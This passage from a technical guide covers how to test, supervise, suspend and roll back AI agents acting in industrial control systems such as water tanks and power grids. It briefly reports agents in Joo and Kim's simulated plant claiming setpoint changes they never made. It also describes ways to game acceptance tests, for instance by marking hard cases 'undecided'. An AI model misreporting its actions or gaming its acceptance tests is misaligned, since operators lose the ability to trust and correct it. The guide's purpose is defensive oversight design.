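| Wrong proposals found | Upper bound | Cases to show 1 in 100 | Cases to show 1 in 10,000 | Time for 1 in 10,000 at five proposals a day |
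|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 30,000 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 47,000 | 26 years |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 63,000 | 35 years |

A test that allows no errors also fails many good systems. If the limit is 1 error in 100 cases, an AI that is wrong once in 200 is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. To pass about three times in four, it would have to be wrong only once in 1,000 cases.

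The operator has to fix the number of cases in advance and count every attempt. An AI that is wrong in 1% of cases has a 5% chance of passing the 300-case test by luck. If the supplier makes ten attempts, adjusting the AI between them without improving it, the chance of at least one pass is 40%.

The formula is also valid only if the cases are independent. Suppose 300 proposals come from 20 storms, and within each storm the AI is either always right or always wrong. The operator then has only 20 independent cases, and the upper bound is about 14% instead of 1%.

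The precision of a miss-rate estimate depends on how often an action was needed. If the tank's level sensor sticks twice in a year of testing and the AI detects it both times, the upper bound on its miss rate is still 78%. Randomly checking quiet periods also turns up too few cases. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example in which 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defective items, so missing one lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Testers can include more of the rare cases, but they must then reweight the results before estimating an overall rate.

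### How low the error rate has to be

The costs from the threshold calculation determine how much testing an action needs. With a reliable reviewer, the threshold for acting alone was (F − r) / (F + D), from the costs of a needless action (F), a review (r) and a delay (D). The highest acceptable share of wrong actions at the threshold is therefore

1 − (F − r) / (F + D) = (r + D) / (F + D).

| Action | F | D | Acceptable share of wrong actions | Correct cases in a row needed |
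|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the pump, hours before an overflow | 100 | 40 | 29% | 9 |
| Switch the PLC to the second level sensor | 60 | 5 | 9% | about 30 |
| An action that could cause a major accident | 100,000 | 9 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

Nine cases are few enough to collect even if the AI rarely proposes to stop the pump. They should have scores close to the threshold, because the AI's accuracy on proposals scored at 0.99 is a poor guide to its accuracy on those scored at 0.72. For the third action, collecting enough evidence in shadow mode at one site would take 16 years, so the operator can forbid that action or require approval for it instead.

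These numbers depend on estimated costs and on the assumption that mistakes are independent. An operator who thinks a needless pump stop might cost 300 instead of 100 should accept at most 12% wrong actions, and it takes about 24 correct cases to show that the system meets that limit.

### What to do about rare events

Engineers can create faults instead of waiting for them to occur. In shadow mode, they can freeze the level reading in the AI's copy of the data while the PLC still receives the real one, and repeat this on dry days, on wet days and during the evening peak. This doesn't endanger the water supply, and it measures how often the AI misses a stuck sensor. However, 300 frozen readings made by the same script test only one kind of fault. A real sensor may drift for a week before it sticks, or stick only when it's cold. Created faults also can't show what share of live alarms will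 be right, because the engineers choose how common the faults are.

For an AI that defends a network, the equivalent test is a simulated attack by a hired team. The team can try methods the supplier did not expect, but the 3/n formula does not bound how often the AI will fail against a real intruder, because the intruder chooses which cases it faces.

Pooling cases across sites saves the most time. If each of K-water's 43 plants produced five comparable proposals a day, they would reach 30,000 in about 140 days. But a high error rate at one site may not show in the pooled rate. If the AI was wrong once in 250 cases at one plant and never at the other 42, its overall error rate would be 1 in 10,750, which is within a limit of 1 in 10,000. The operator therefore also has to check each site separately, using far fewer cases.

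Narrowing the AI's scope reduces what the test has to prove. The operator might let the AI change the setpoint only in dry weather, between 3.8 and 4.2 metres, where a mistake does so little harm that the test can tolerate more errors. The results don't justify wider authority later, and they don't cover storms, when the operators might most want help.

### Draft Annex 22 as a model for written test rules

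A test is easier to trust when somebody writes down the pass criteria before it begins. Medicines manufacturers in the European Union may soon have to do this under PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). PIC/S is an international association of medicines inspectorates. The draft covers AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It doesn't apply to water works or refineries, but most of its test rules would work there.

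A process specialist first describes the AI's task and its possible inputs, including rare ones, and divides the inputs into subgroups where useful. For the tank, the subgroups could be storms, dry days and maintenance periods. A process specialist then sets acceptance criteria, which may differ between subgroups. The criteria must require the AI to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well that process works. A utility that has never counted its operators' mistakes would have to do so first.

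Under the rules on independent test data, the people who develop and train the model must never have had access to test data split from the same pool as the training data. The system has to log each access to the test data, and the manufacturer has to record when and how many times it has used them for testing. If a smaller organisation can't keep staff apart, somebody who might have seen the test data may work on the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't. The manufacturer must also justify excluding any data, and PIC/S discourages test data made by generative AI.

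During the test, the system logs the model's confidence score for each outcome, where applicable. The model needs a suitable threshold, and the manufacturer should consider having it return "undecided" instead of an unreliable answer when a score is very low. In a plant, "undecided" would usually mean asking a person.

An AI can keep its error rate low by marking many cases as undecided, which can make it look more useful than it is. Suppose it decides 600 of 1,000 cases, gets six wrong and marks the other 400 as undecided. Its error rate on the cases it decided is 1%, but somebody else has to handle the remaining 40%, which are probably the hardest. The acceptance criteria should therefore limit the share of undecided cases as well as the share of errors.

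The draft requires enough data for "adequate statistical confidence" in every subgroup but gives no numerical thresholds or sample sizes. It covers predictions and classifications, so a plant would also have to test the actions themselves.

Annex 22 still appears to be a draft in early December 2026. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, called it a draft on 4 November in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The public consultation ran from July to October 2025. In February, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 comments and expected the final document to be published by the end of the year. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a fourth-quarter target for giving the European Commission a final text, so publication could easily slip into 2027.

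The main dispute is over which AI systems to allow. The draft excludes models that keep learning during use and models that can give different outputs for the same input, and it rules out large language models for critical tasks. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that many respondents instead wanted restrictions based on the risk of each use. EMA then planned a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 on whether guardrails could make such models acceptable. One question in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* is whether some critical decisions should remain off limits regardless of guardrails.

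Language models would still be hard to test under the other rules if the ban were removed. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that manufacturers usually can't prove that a language model wasn't trained on the test data, because they don't know what it was trained on. Plants produce new data every day, so they could largely solve this problem by testing on data recorded after the model's training ended, but poorly calibrated confidence is harder to fix.

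### When to give the AI more authority

Jarmak, writing about AI coding agents, recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within one class of action. Evidence from one class doesn't justify more authority in another, and some actions always require approval. The same approach suits a plant. A year of good setpoint changes is evidence about the AI's demand forecasts but has little bearing on whether it can recognise an intruder.

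A common suggestion is to let an AI act alone once operators approve 95% of its proposals. No published measurement appears to support this figure, and no study appears to relate it to the harm an AI does once approval is no longer required. With five proposals a day, a 95% approval rate means about 91 rejected proposals a year, all of which the AI would carry out if it acted alone. That may be acceptable for small setpoint changes but not for an action that could flood neighbouring properties. Given the costs in the table above, up to 29% of actions can be wrong in one case but only 0.01% in another. The 95% upper bounds often used in statistics describe the certainty of an estimate, not how often the AI should be right, though the shared number may make the approval figure sound scientific.

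Reviewers can also approve wrong answers, so a high approval rate doesn't show that the AI is correct. Bhandari describes in Pharmaceutical Online how a drug manufacturer used AI to classify the risk of production incidents. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable, but a review of several months of results showed that the AI had rated every incident at one site as medium or low risk, although some were high. The AI had learned from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, and it gave a low score when it didn't find words such as "sterile".

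When most proposals are routine, high agreement is easy to reach. In another of Jarmak's examples, two graders check 100 items. Both accept 85, both reject five, and they disagree on ten. They agree 90% of the time, but graders who each accepted 90% at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

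If both graders accept everything, they agree 100% of the time, but kappa is undefined because the agreement expected by chance is also 100%. Likewise, if an operator approves every proposal, those approvals are not evidence that the AI is ready. Approval rates also don't count needed actions that the AI failed to propose.

A better test uses outcomes. Before letting the AI switch sensors on its own, the operator could require that technicians have checked at least 30 proposals near the threshold and found all of them correct. The cases should come from more than one season, and the AI should also have detected most of the faults that engineers created. Approval records are still useful for finding cases to examine, especially those where an operator refused and the AI turned out to be right.

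### How often protective relays are wrong

Protective relays have acted without human approval for about a century, so their record is a useful comparison. The power industry's term "misoperation" covers relays that trip needlessly, too slowly or not at all. According to ReliabilityFirst, NERC calculates each region's misoperation rate by dividing misoperations by all protection system operations.

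The latest figures are regional. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations on the western grid, a rate of 4.3%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be about 3.3% to 5.6%, so the quarter isn't good evidence of an improvement on the 4.55% for 2024. In *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, Bernhagen gives a rate of nearly 6% for the Midwest Reliability Organization's region in 2024, the lowest in six years, and a similar projection for 2025.

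Relays are therefore right roughly 95% of the time, but the industry isn't satisfied with this rate, so it is weak support for the 95% cutoff. NERC listed misoperations as an area of concern in 2025 because they can make a disturbance much worse. They were involved in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC reported for 2024 and 46 of the 70 for 2023, according to RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs*.

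The rate also leaves out the time when a relay correctly does nothing. A relay may operate only a few times a year, so a 5% error rate can mean one mistake in many years. An AI that acts five times a day with the same rate makes one every four days on average. Grid engineers also install backup relays in case the first one fails, and they can trace most mistakes to a setting, a broken part or a communication fault. An AI with a 5% error rate would do more damage than relays with the same rate if it acts more often or has no backup. WECC adds that a falling rate doesn't fully capture how severe the mistakes are.

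### Drift and model updates

A test result becomes less useful as the plant changes. At the tank, the pump wears, a technician replaces the level sensor, and a new housing estate raises demand. In later data, most of Shi and colleagues' detectors flagged far more normal readings than their thresholds were meant to allow.

The operator can watch for drift in the AI's inputs and in its accuracy. Changes in the inputs show up immediately, for example when the incoming water is colder or cloudier than anything in the test data. They don't prove that the AI has become less accurate, since it may still work well with cold water. Changes in accuracy are more direct evidence of a problem but take longer to find, because somebody has to establish whether each action was right. Draft Annex 22 would require monitoring of both.

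Suppose an AI's error rate rises from 1% to 5% of its actions, and the operator suspends it after any block of 100 actions with at least three errors. This rule detects the change in 88% of blocks, but it also suspends an unchanged AI in 8% of blocks. At five actions a day, each block takes 20 days to fill, so the operator also needs a faster signal for an AI that can do serious damage in a day.

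Updates cause sudden changes. The draft annex would require the manufacturer to assess whether any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process calls for a new test, and to justify a decision not to retest. A new sensor would count as such a change. In a plant, recalibrating the confidence scores should count too, because the same threshold may then allow different actions.

Frequent updates make full retesting difficult. In a set of discussion questions, Idaho National Laboratory, a US government energy laboratory, says traditional OT frameworks were designed for one update a year, whereas operators might now receive three a week. At that rate, about 25 newer versions would arrive during a 300-case test, which takes 60 days at five proposals a day.

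Much of this testing can be automated. The operator keeps a bank of past cases with known answers, runs each new version on it and compares the results with the old version's case by case. If the versions differ on only 40 of 10,000 cases, engineers can study those 40. Because both versions run on the same cases, this comparison also measures the difference between them with less uncertainty than comparing two separate averages. But a supplier who sees the results repeatedly will start fitting the model to the bank, so the operator should add new cases and keep some hidden. The new version can then run in shadow mode while the old one continues to control the system. If the contract lets operators refuse updates, they can also install them less often, with exceptions for urgent security fixes.

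An AI that learns continuously has no fixed version to test. The operator can instead freeze the model, retrain a copy on recent data and treat the copy as an update. The AI then adapts later to changes in the plant, but an attacker cannot gradually teach the live model that an attack is normal.

### When to suspend authority

Some events should suspend the AI's authority before anyone has counted its mistakes:

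- The inputs leave the range covered by the tests, or a sensor that the AI relies on fails.
- The model, its settings or its threshold differ from the tested version.
- The AI's account of its actions disagrees with the plant's records, as happened in some of Joo and Kim's runs.
- The safety layer suddenly refuses far more commands than usual.
- The record of the AI's decisions stops, so nobody could investigate a mistake.
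- A single wrong action causes serious harm, or would have done so if another safeguard had not worked.

Software can detect most of these and return the AI to giving advice, while the PLC continues its usual program. The operator can set the limit for each trigger from the shadow-mode record. If the safety layer blocked at most two commands a day in three months of testing, ten blocked commands in one day are a good reason to suspend the AI. Tight limits cause needless suspensions, which are harmful where the plant depends on the AI to act quickly.

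How much to suspend depends on the cause. A wrong demand forecast may justify stopping setpoint changes at one tank. A faulty update affects every site that installed it, so the operator should suspend that version everywhere, even if only one tank has had a problem.

The same discussion questions from Idaho National Laboratory include whether an operator can detect an AI failure in real time and isolate or remove the AI without shutting down operations. The operator can answer this with a drill in which engineers trigger each suspension on the hardware-in-the-loop system, then repeat some on the live plant at a quiet time.

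Normal readings alone aren't enough reason to restore an AI's authority to act. NERC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction* offers a precedent from grid relays. The standard is meant to make owners identify and correct the causes of misoperations. For an AI, engineers would find the cause, add the case to the test bank, check whether the same fault could occur at other sites and test the corrected version. If they can't find the cause, they can restore authority only for actions that the fault is unlikely to affect.

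## When a person should approve, and whether approval works

A person can oversee an AI's action before, during or after it. Under approval, the AI waits until a person agrees, so at the water tank it asks before it stops the pump. Under supervision, the AI acts at once and a person can stop the action while it runs. At the tank, the AI stops the pump and an operator can restart it. Under review, a person checks the finished action and can only repair the damage and prevent a repeat, as when an engineer goes through the week's pump stops on Monday.

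Approval requires a person's attention for every action. Supervision requires less, but operators who watch automation for long periods lose track of what the plant is doing, and then have to take over suddenly when the automation fails. Reviewers can work without time pressure, but they see the action too late to prevent it.

### Who would let an AI act alone

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise limiting active AI control without a human in the loop, both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly for some control tasks. They argue that people supply context, catch errors and stay in practice for emergencies. They also warn that problems with an AI in direct control can escalate before operators notice, which is a reason not to rely on supervision alone.

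Ghanem would automate only passive, reversible steps that are unlikely to affect production, such as recording more network traffic for a limited time, which wastes some storage if it proves needless. Restricting commands to a PLC can stop a production line, so it would still need approval unless the operator had authorised it in advance for a specific emergency.

Kang and colleagues are less strict. Their reversible automated state lets an AI isolate a single machine without human approval if staff have already rehearsed how to reverse it. Two people must approve high-impact actions that affect user identities or customer-facing systems.

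*Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026) goes furthest towards removing human approval. The paper, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, covers naval and aeronautical systems. One of its design principles is "as autonomous as possible", because attacks often run at machine speed while a security team has to make hundreds of decisions during an incident. An owner would give the system little autonomy at first and increase it as the system becomes better at judging its own condition. At the highest level, the system would make high-stakes decisions without a person.

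Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that AI models in an isolated laboratory run by the consulting firm Booz Allen took just over 16 minutes to get from a breached perimeter to an industrial control network. Industry is also pressing for faster defences. The OT Cyber Coalition asks the US government to enable the use of AI for cyber defence in OT in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants.

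Attack speed is a good reason to let an AI block a connection quickly, but not to let it run a pump, because ordinary process faults don't develop faster when an attacker moves quickly. The argument also assumes the AI has identified a real intruder. Where most alarms are false, a faster response mainly interrupts legitimate work sooner. None of these sources measured whether approval or autonomy led to less harm.

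### The chance that somebody intervenes in time

Kang and colleagues turn human oversight into a number that an auditor can check:

P = Pr[qualified override within τ | control state, time]

τ is the time allowed, and the control state is the degree of authority the AI has at that moment. Somebody who can press the button but can't judge the action doesn't count as "qualified". An operator estimates P from records of who was on call, tests of the override channels, and logs of how quickly people acknowledged alerts.

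Kang and colleagues give no measured times, so here are invented results from 100 unannounced drills at the tank. Each time runs from the AI's alert until a qualified person has stopped the pump.

| Completed within | By day (50 drills) | At night (50 drills) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 60% | 10% |
| 15 minutes | 88% | 40% |
| 30 minutes | 96% | 70% |
| 60 minutes | 98% | 88% |

If the water is ten centimetres below the rim and rising 20 centimetres an hour, the tank will overflow in 30 minutes. The chance of a timely intervention is then 96% by day and 70% at night. Against an intruder who needs 15 minutes to reach the PLC, it is 88% by day and 40% at night. With fifty drills, the true figure behind the 70% could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. The threshold formula includes the chance of a late answer in the cost of asking.

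Kang and colleagues test the 95th percentile of response time, the time within which 95% of overrides are complete, because an average would hide the slow cases. In this example, the 95th percentile is under 30 minutes by day, which is fast enough to prevent the overflow, but over an hour at night, which is too slow.

The time available also depends on the form of oversight. If the AI asks before stopping the pump, somebody has to answer within 30 minutes. If it wrongly stops the pump without asking, somebody has almost twenty hours to restart it before the tank runs dry. At night, supervision is therefore safer than approval for this action. An action that does its damage in seconds, such as opening the wrong valve in a chemical plant, needs approval beforehand or a safety layer that blocks it, because nobody could stop it in time.

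A person can respond promptly to an alarm and still respond wrongly. In 2019, flammable naphtha overflowed towards the fuel system of BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, and operators closed a valve before the naphtha reached the furnaces. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery added no engineered safeguard against such an overflow afterwards, and in September 2022 it happened again. An operator noticed the high-level alarm on a drum and radioed colleagues, who began draining the drum by hand. The refinery had no written procedure for a high level in that drum. Employees released liquid onto the ground, the vapour ignited, and two of them died. The Board recommended engineered safeguards that don't rely solely on human intervention.

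*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lets a plant claim that an alarm relying on an operator to act reduces risk by a factor of up to ten. A plant that claims more has to treat the whole arrangement as a safety instrumented system. The guidance doesn't cover AI, but applying the same caution would mean assuming that a reviewer will let through at least one in ten dangerous proposals.

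### Do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. People may overlook a problem that the system didn't flag, or act on its bad advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants on an AI-assisted annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. An approval screen that requires one click to approve but a written explanation to reject may therefore encourage people to approve.

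*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Months of good AI proposals in a plant could build trust in the same way.

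A 2025 study of radiography, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a much smaller effect. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). AI advice can therefore improve decisions on average while making people worse at catching its mistakes. That average is a poor guide for a plant if the few mistakes are the ones that cause floods.

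Automation bias may also be weaker when people have a stake in the result. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias, and the four that did not all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the AI carefully. Control room operators have a reason to check it, but they may be tired, busy or alone.

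The most relevant recent experiment took place in a simulated control room. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) asked 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to handle three faults in a formaldehyde plant, and analysed the results of 87. Each of the four groups had more support than the one before. The last group had an AI that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

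In the two easier scenarios, people with the AI reacted and recovered faster than those who had the same alarms and on-screen procedures without it. In the third, where a reactor threatened to overheat during a flood of alarms, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. The AI didn't significantly reduce the error rate in any scenario. Prioritizing important alarms did reduce errors during the flood, but this was one of about thirty comparisons between the groups with and without prioritization, so it could be chance. The experiment compared levels of support rather than good and bad advice, so it can't show whether operators would reject a wrong proposal.

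*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision aids used in a power grid control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line and leaves them in full control. Choosing between plans may take more thought than approving a single proposal.

One bad approval isn't enough to tell whether automation bias was the cause. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), establishing a psychological bias usually takes many data points. A plant could collect them by mixing deliberately wrong proposals into the real ones, with the safety layer set to block any that reviewers approve. If reviewers reject all 30 of 30 such proposals, the 95% upper bound on the share they miss is about 10%. Running 30 tests at two a week takes 15 weeks.

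### How many requests can one operator handle?

Approval requests compete with alarms for the same person's attention, and the process industries already have limits on alarm rates. According to a presentation by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021), the international standard IEC 62682 accepts an average of one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes of an upset. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, recommends fewer than one every ten minutes in normal operation.

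The EEMUA limit of about one alarm every ten minutes allows an operator about 72 alarms in a twelve-hour shift. If the plant already produces 50, there is room for 22 approval requests. At five minutes each, these take 110 minutes, or 15% of the shift. If K-water's dosing AI needed approval each time it repeated its analysis, it would generate between 144 and 720 requests per shift.

Network defence can produce fewer requests. In Ghanem's simulated factory, the AI sent an analyst 11 harmless events a day, or about five or six per shift, compared with 22 a day for simple adaptive rules. However, an analyst covering 13 such factories would reach the limit of 72 on false alarms alone.

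Operators may receive too many alarms even at a plant that meets common targets. Emerson, which makes control systems, gives a typical target of fewer than 288 alarms per operator per day and recommends action above 432. At an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators routinely ignored alarms that came 300 to 400 times a day, according to HPOG, an oil and gas industry group. If one operator received them all, that rate would exceed Emerson's target but not its action limit.

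The load is also uneven. IChemE bases its definition of an alarm flood on the American standard ISA-18.2 and the EEMUA guidance. A flood begins at more than about ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. Before the Toledo fire, operators received 3,712 alarms in nearly twelve hours, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board says contributed to delays and errors. That averages about 52 every ten minutes, and AIHA (2024), an occupational health association, gives a peak of 281. The Board has asked for ISA-18.2 to include targets for individual floods, such as their duration and peak rate.

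An AI is likely to make most of its requests during an upset, when the operator has least time to read them. It can reduce the load by requesting approval for a plan instead of for every step. For example, one request could cover all setpoint changes between 4.0 and 4.6 metres until ten in the evening. When there are too many requests for the operator to handle, the AI should hold back minor ones, and the plant needs a safe default for urgent ones that go unanswered.

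### What an approval screen must show

Kang and colleagues argue that a dashboard provides oversight only if a qualified person can both understand the action and override it in time. They would show the possible actions, the affected equipment, whether each action is within scope, how uncertain the AI is, the consequences and the means of reversal. Ghanem adds the evidence that most influenced the AI and the expected costs and benefits. For the tank, the screen might show this:

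| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Switch the PLC from level sensor 1 to sensor 2 |
| AI's evidence | Sensor 1 has read 3.40 m for an hour with the pump running, but the flows imply 3.60 m |
| Independent evidence | A camera shows the gauge on the tank wall at about 3.6 m |
| Confidence | 75% that the switch will help; the AI may act alone above 91% |
| Scope | Permitted with approval; no maintenance under way |
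| If the switch is wrong | The pump follows the worse sensor |
| If nothing changes | The tank overflows in about twelve hours |
| Reversal | Switch back to sensor 1; takes effect at once |
| Deadline and default | In one hour, call the duty engineer and change nothing |

The independent evidence matters because the AI's own explanation can be wrong in the same way as its proposal. In Joo and Kim's plant, agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. Both agencies consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT.

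The screen should also make rejecting a proposal as easy as approving it, and offer an "I need more time" option when the process can wait. Otherwise, an unsure reviewer may approve the action just to clear the request.

### When nobody answers

Every approval request needs a deadline and a default response. In Ghanem's design, an action that lacks the required approval fails the safety layer's checks, so if nobody responds, the safe fallback replaces it. Finner and colleagues suggest the opposite default for one action in a vehicle navigation program. Before the software switches to a backup and restarts its main component, a countdown appears, and the user can choose "execute now" or "postpone". If the user does neither, the switch goes ahead. Users can't postpone these restarts indefinitely.

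The better default depends on what happens if the AI does nothing. If the tank is about to overflow and the deadline has passed, asking is no longer useful, so the threshold without a reviewer applies. With the earlier costs, that threshold is 0.2, so an AI that estimates a 50% chance of an overflow should stop the pump. If the request is to change the control logic and there is no immediate danger, the AI should leave the logic unchanged.

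If the AI acts when a reviewer hasn't answered its request for approval, it is still acting autonomously, and at a lower confidence than it would normally need. The operator therefore has to include these actions in the authorised scope and test them separately. Results from cases in which a reviewer answered don't show how often these actions would be right.

The request should go to somebody else before the default takes effect. In the night drills, one person responded within 15 minutes 40% of the time. If the AI calls two people at once and their responses are independent, the chance that at least one responds in time rises to 64%. The gain will be smaller if both depend on the same phone network or are dealing with the same emergency.

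An intruder who learns how the system treats unanswered approval requests can exploit that default. If the system refuses them, the intruder can attack at night or during an alarm flood, when operators may not respond. A system that approves them is also vulnerable, because the intruder can fake signs of an overflow at three in the morning and have the AI stop the pump. Limiting the AI to one unanswered action at a time reduces this second risk, since after stopping the pump it would have to reach a person before it could also isolate the operators' water-level screen.

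## How a wrong action is reversed

Reversing an action usually restores a setting but leaves some of the effects in place. If an AI mistakenly stops the pump that fills a town's water tank, an operator can restart the pump in seconds. But the town has kept using water, so the tank is lower than it would have been.

Rollback returns settings, software or network access to their previous state. If the AI lowered the water-level setpoint from four metres to two, rollback changes it back to four, but the pump then needs hours to replace the missing water.

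A compensating action counters the effect of an earlier action that nobody can undo. A utility can't take back chlorine that is already in the tank, but it can add a chemical that neutralises it. This can also go wrong, since too much of that chemical leaves the water without disinfection.

Restoring from backup replaces damaged software or data with a stored copy. It also erases every change made after that copy, including the correct ones.

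Fallback hands control from the AI to conventional automation or to people. It prevents further mistakes by the AI but doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones. If the AI has let the level in a tank fall to one metre, the level is still one metre when the PLC takes over.

### What six reversals leave behind

| Wrong action | How to reverse it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a network connection | Remove the block | Missing readings, and old commands waiting in a queue |
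| Changing a setpoint | Restore the old value | The process takes time to return, and products made meanwhile may be faulty |
| Overwriting controller logic | Load a verified copy | Later changes are missing, and the process may have drifted |
| Opening a breaker | Close it after checks | Customers have lost power, and restored demand may overload the line |
| Overdosing the water supply | Correct the dose, then dilute or neutralise | Some people have already drunk the water |
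| Tripping a furnace | Follow the start-up procedure | Lost production, heat stress and a dangerous restart |

An open breaker can be closed again, but not always safely. If it has split an alternating-current grid in two, the voltages on the two sides no longer rise and fall together, and closing the breaker at the wrong moment can damage a generator. A relay can block the closing command until the two sides match. The operator also has to make sure that nobody has started work on the dead line. After a long power cut, heaters and refrigerators all switch on at once, so the line may carry much more current than before.

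An overdose of chlorine is harder to reverse. CyberScoop gives the example of a generative model that misreads unusual sensor values at a waterworks and makes a recommendation that changes the chemical dose. Correcting the dose only stops the excess in the tank from growing. If the tank holds 800 cubic metres and the town draws 60 an hour, correctly dosed water takes about nine hours to halve the excess, assuming it mixes well. Closing the outlet protects people sooner, but it cuts off the town unless another tank can supply it.

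A furnace that has tripped may contain unburned fuel, which could explode if operators relit the burners immediately. They first blow air through the furnace for several minutes, check that the fuel valves don't leak, and then light the burners in order. This is a new start-up with its own hazards, so a general "undo" command should never try to reverse a furnace trip.

Operators can classify actions by the harm that remains after the best available reversal. Recording extra network traffic leaves almost none. Restarting a needlessly stopped pump keeps the loss from growing. A chemical overdose needs a compensating action, and an injury or washed-out ground may be permanent. An action's class can change over time. For example, a pump stop that is harmless at noon can leave a town without water by the next morning.

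### Saving the old state

Rollback needs information that the AI's action may overwrite. Before the AI raises the setpoint from 4.0 to 4.6 metres, the safety layer can save the old value, the time, the person who set it and whether the PLC was in automatic mode. It should also save the levels at which the pump starts and stops, if they change with the setpoint. The layer then writes the new value and reads it back. The saved copy should be stored where the AI can't alter it, or the same fault could damage both the setting and the copy needed to restore it.

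In Ghanem's design, the safety layer checks whether a rollback is feasible before it allows an action. When the AI suspects ransomware or another destructive attack, the design also calls for checks on the backups, recovery paths and security logs before strong containment. This order matters because isolating a server may cut off the only route to its backup.

Rollbacks need an allowance separate from the layer's daily limit on setpoint changes, though the absolute limits still apply. Suppose the layer allows 30 centimetres of changes a day and the AI has used all 30 in the wrong direction. If the rollback counts towards the same limit, the layer will block it.

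### Actions that expire and changes that need confirmation

Some actions can reverse themselves. For example, the AI might block a suspicious computer for 30 minutes at a time:

1. The AI sends the firewall the block together with its duration.
2. The firewall applies the block and starts its own timer.
3. Before the time runs out, the AI looks at fresh evidence and either renews the block or lets it lapse.
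4. After a fixed number of renewals, only a person can extend it.
5. Without a renewal, the firewall removes the block.

The timer that lifts a block has to run in the firewall, because if it ran in the AI and the AI crashed, the block would stay in place. Ghanem's design also tightens selected connections for a defined period, and returns to the baseline if the suspicious activity turns out to be legitimate maintenance. An intruder can wait for a block to expire, so the system should keep monitoring the computer after it reconnects.

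An action should expire automatically only if the old state is the safer one. If the AI stopped the pump because the water was just below the rim, a timer that restarted the pump after 30 minutes could cause an overflow. The pump should stay off until somebody has checked the level.

Network engineers use a related method when they reconfigure a remote device. The device saves its current configuration, applies the new one and waits perhaps ten minutes for the engineer to confirm the change. If the change cuts the engineer's connection, no confirmation arrives and the device restores the old configuration. An AI can use the same method, but its confirmation shows only that it can still reach the device. A separate check should confirm that the operators' screens and the PLC can still communicate. Ten minutes is also too short to judge most changes to the process, since the water in the tank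 rises only about three centimetres in that time.

Select-before-operate commands, which are common on power grids, prevent some wrong actions before they happen. The control centre first sends a "select" message naming a breaker and the intended operation. The device checks that it can carry out the command and repeats it back. If the reply matches, the control centre sends "operate", and the device acts only if this second message matches the first and arrives within a short time. A garbled message that names breaker 41 instead of 14 therefore doesn't open either breaker. The method doesn't catch bad judgement, because an AI that has wrongly chosen breaker 41 will select it and then operate it. It could catch some of these errors if a person or a separate program had to send the second message.

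### When the old value is wrong

Restoring the old value works only if it still suits the plant's current condition. For example, the AI might wrongly judge that one of a tank's two level sensors has stuck and switch the PLC to the other. If a technician removes the original sensor for cleaning the next day, a rollback after that would switch the PLC back to a missing sensor.

A report to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes an incident at Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia that did not involve AI. During a test, water had filled a vessel that collects discharge from the control rod system when the reactor shuts down. A high level in this vessel triggers the reactor's protection system, so staff had set a switch to bypass that trigger. The written procedure included returning the switch to "normal" but not waiting for the vessel to drain first. When staff moved the switch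 back, the protection system activated. The plant changed the procedure so that staff first verify that the high-level alarm has cleared.

For an AI's setpoint change, the rollback software can make three checks:

- Is the present value still the one the AI wrote? If an operator has since changed 4.6 metres to 4.5, the software should leave it alone.
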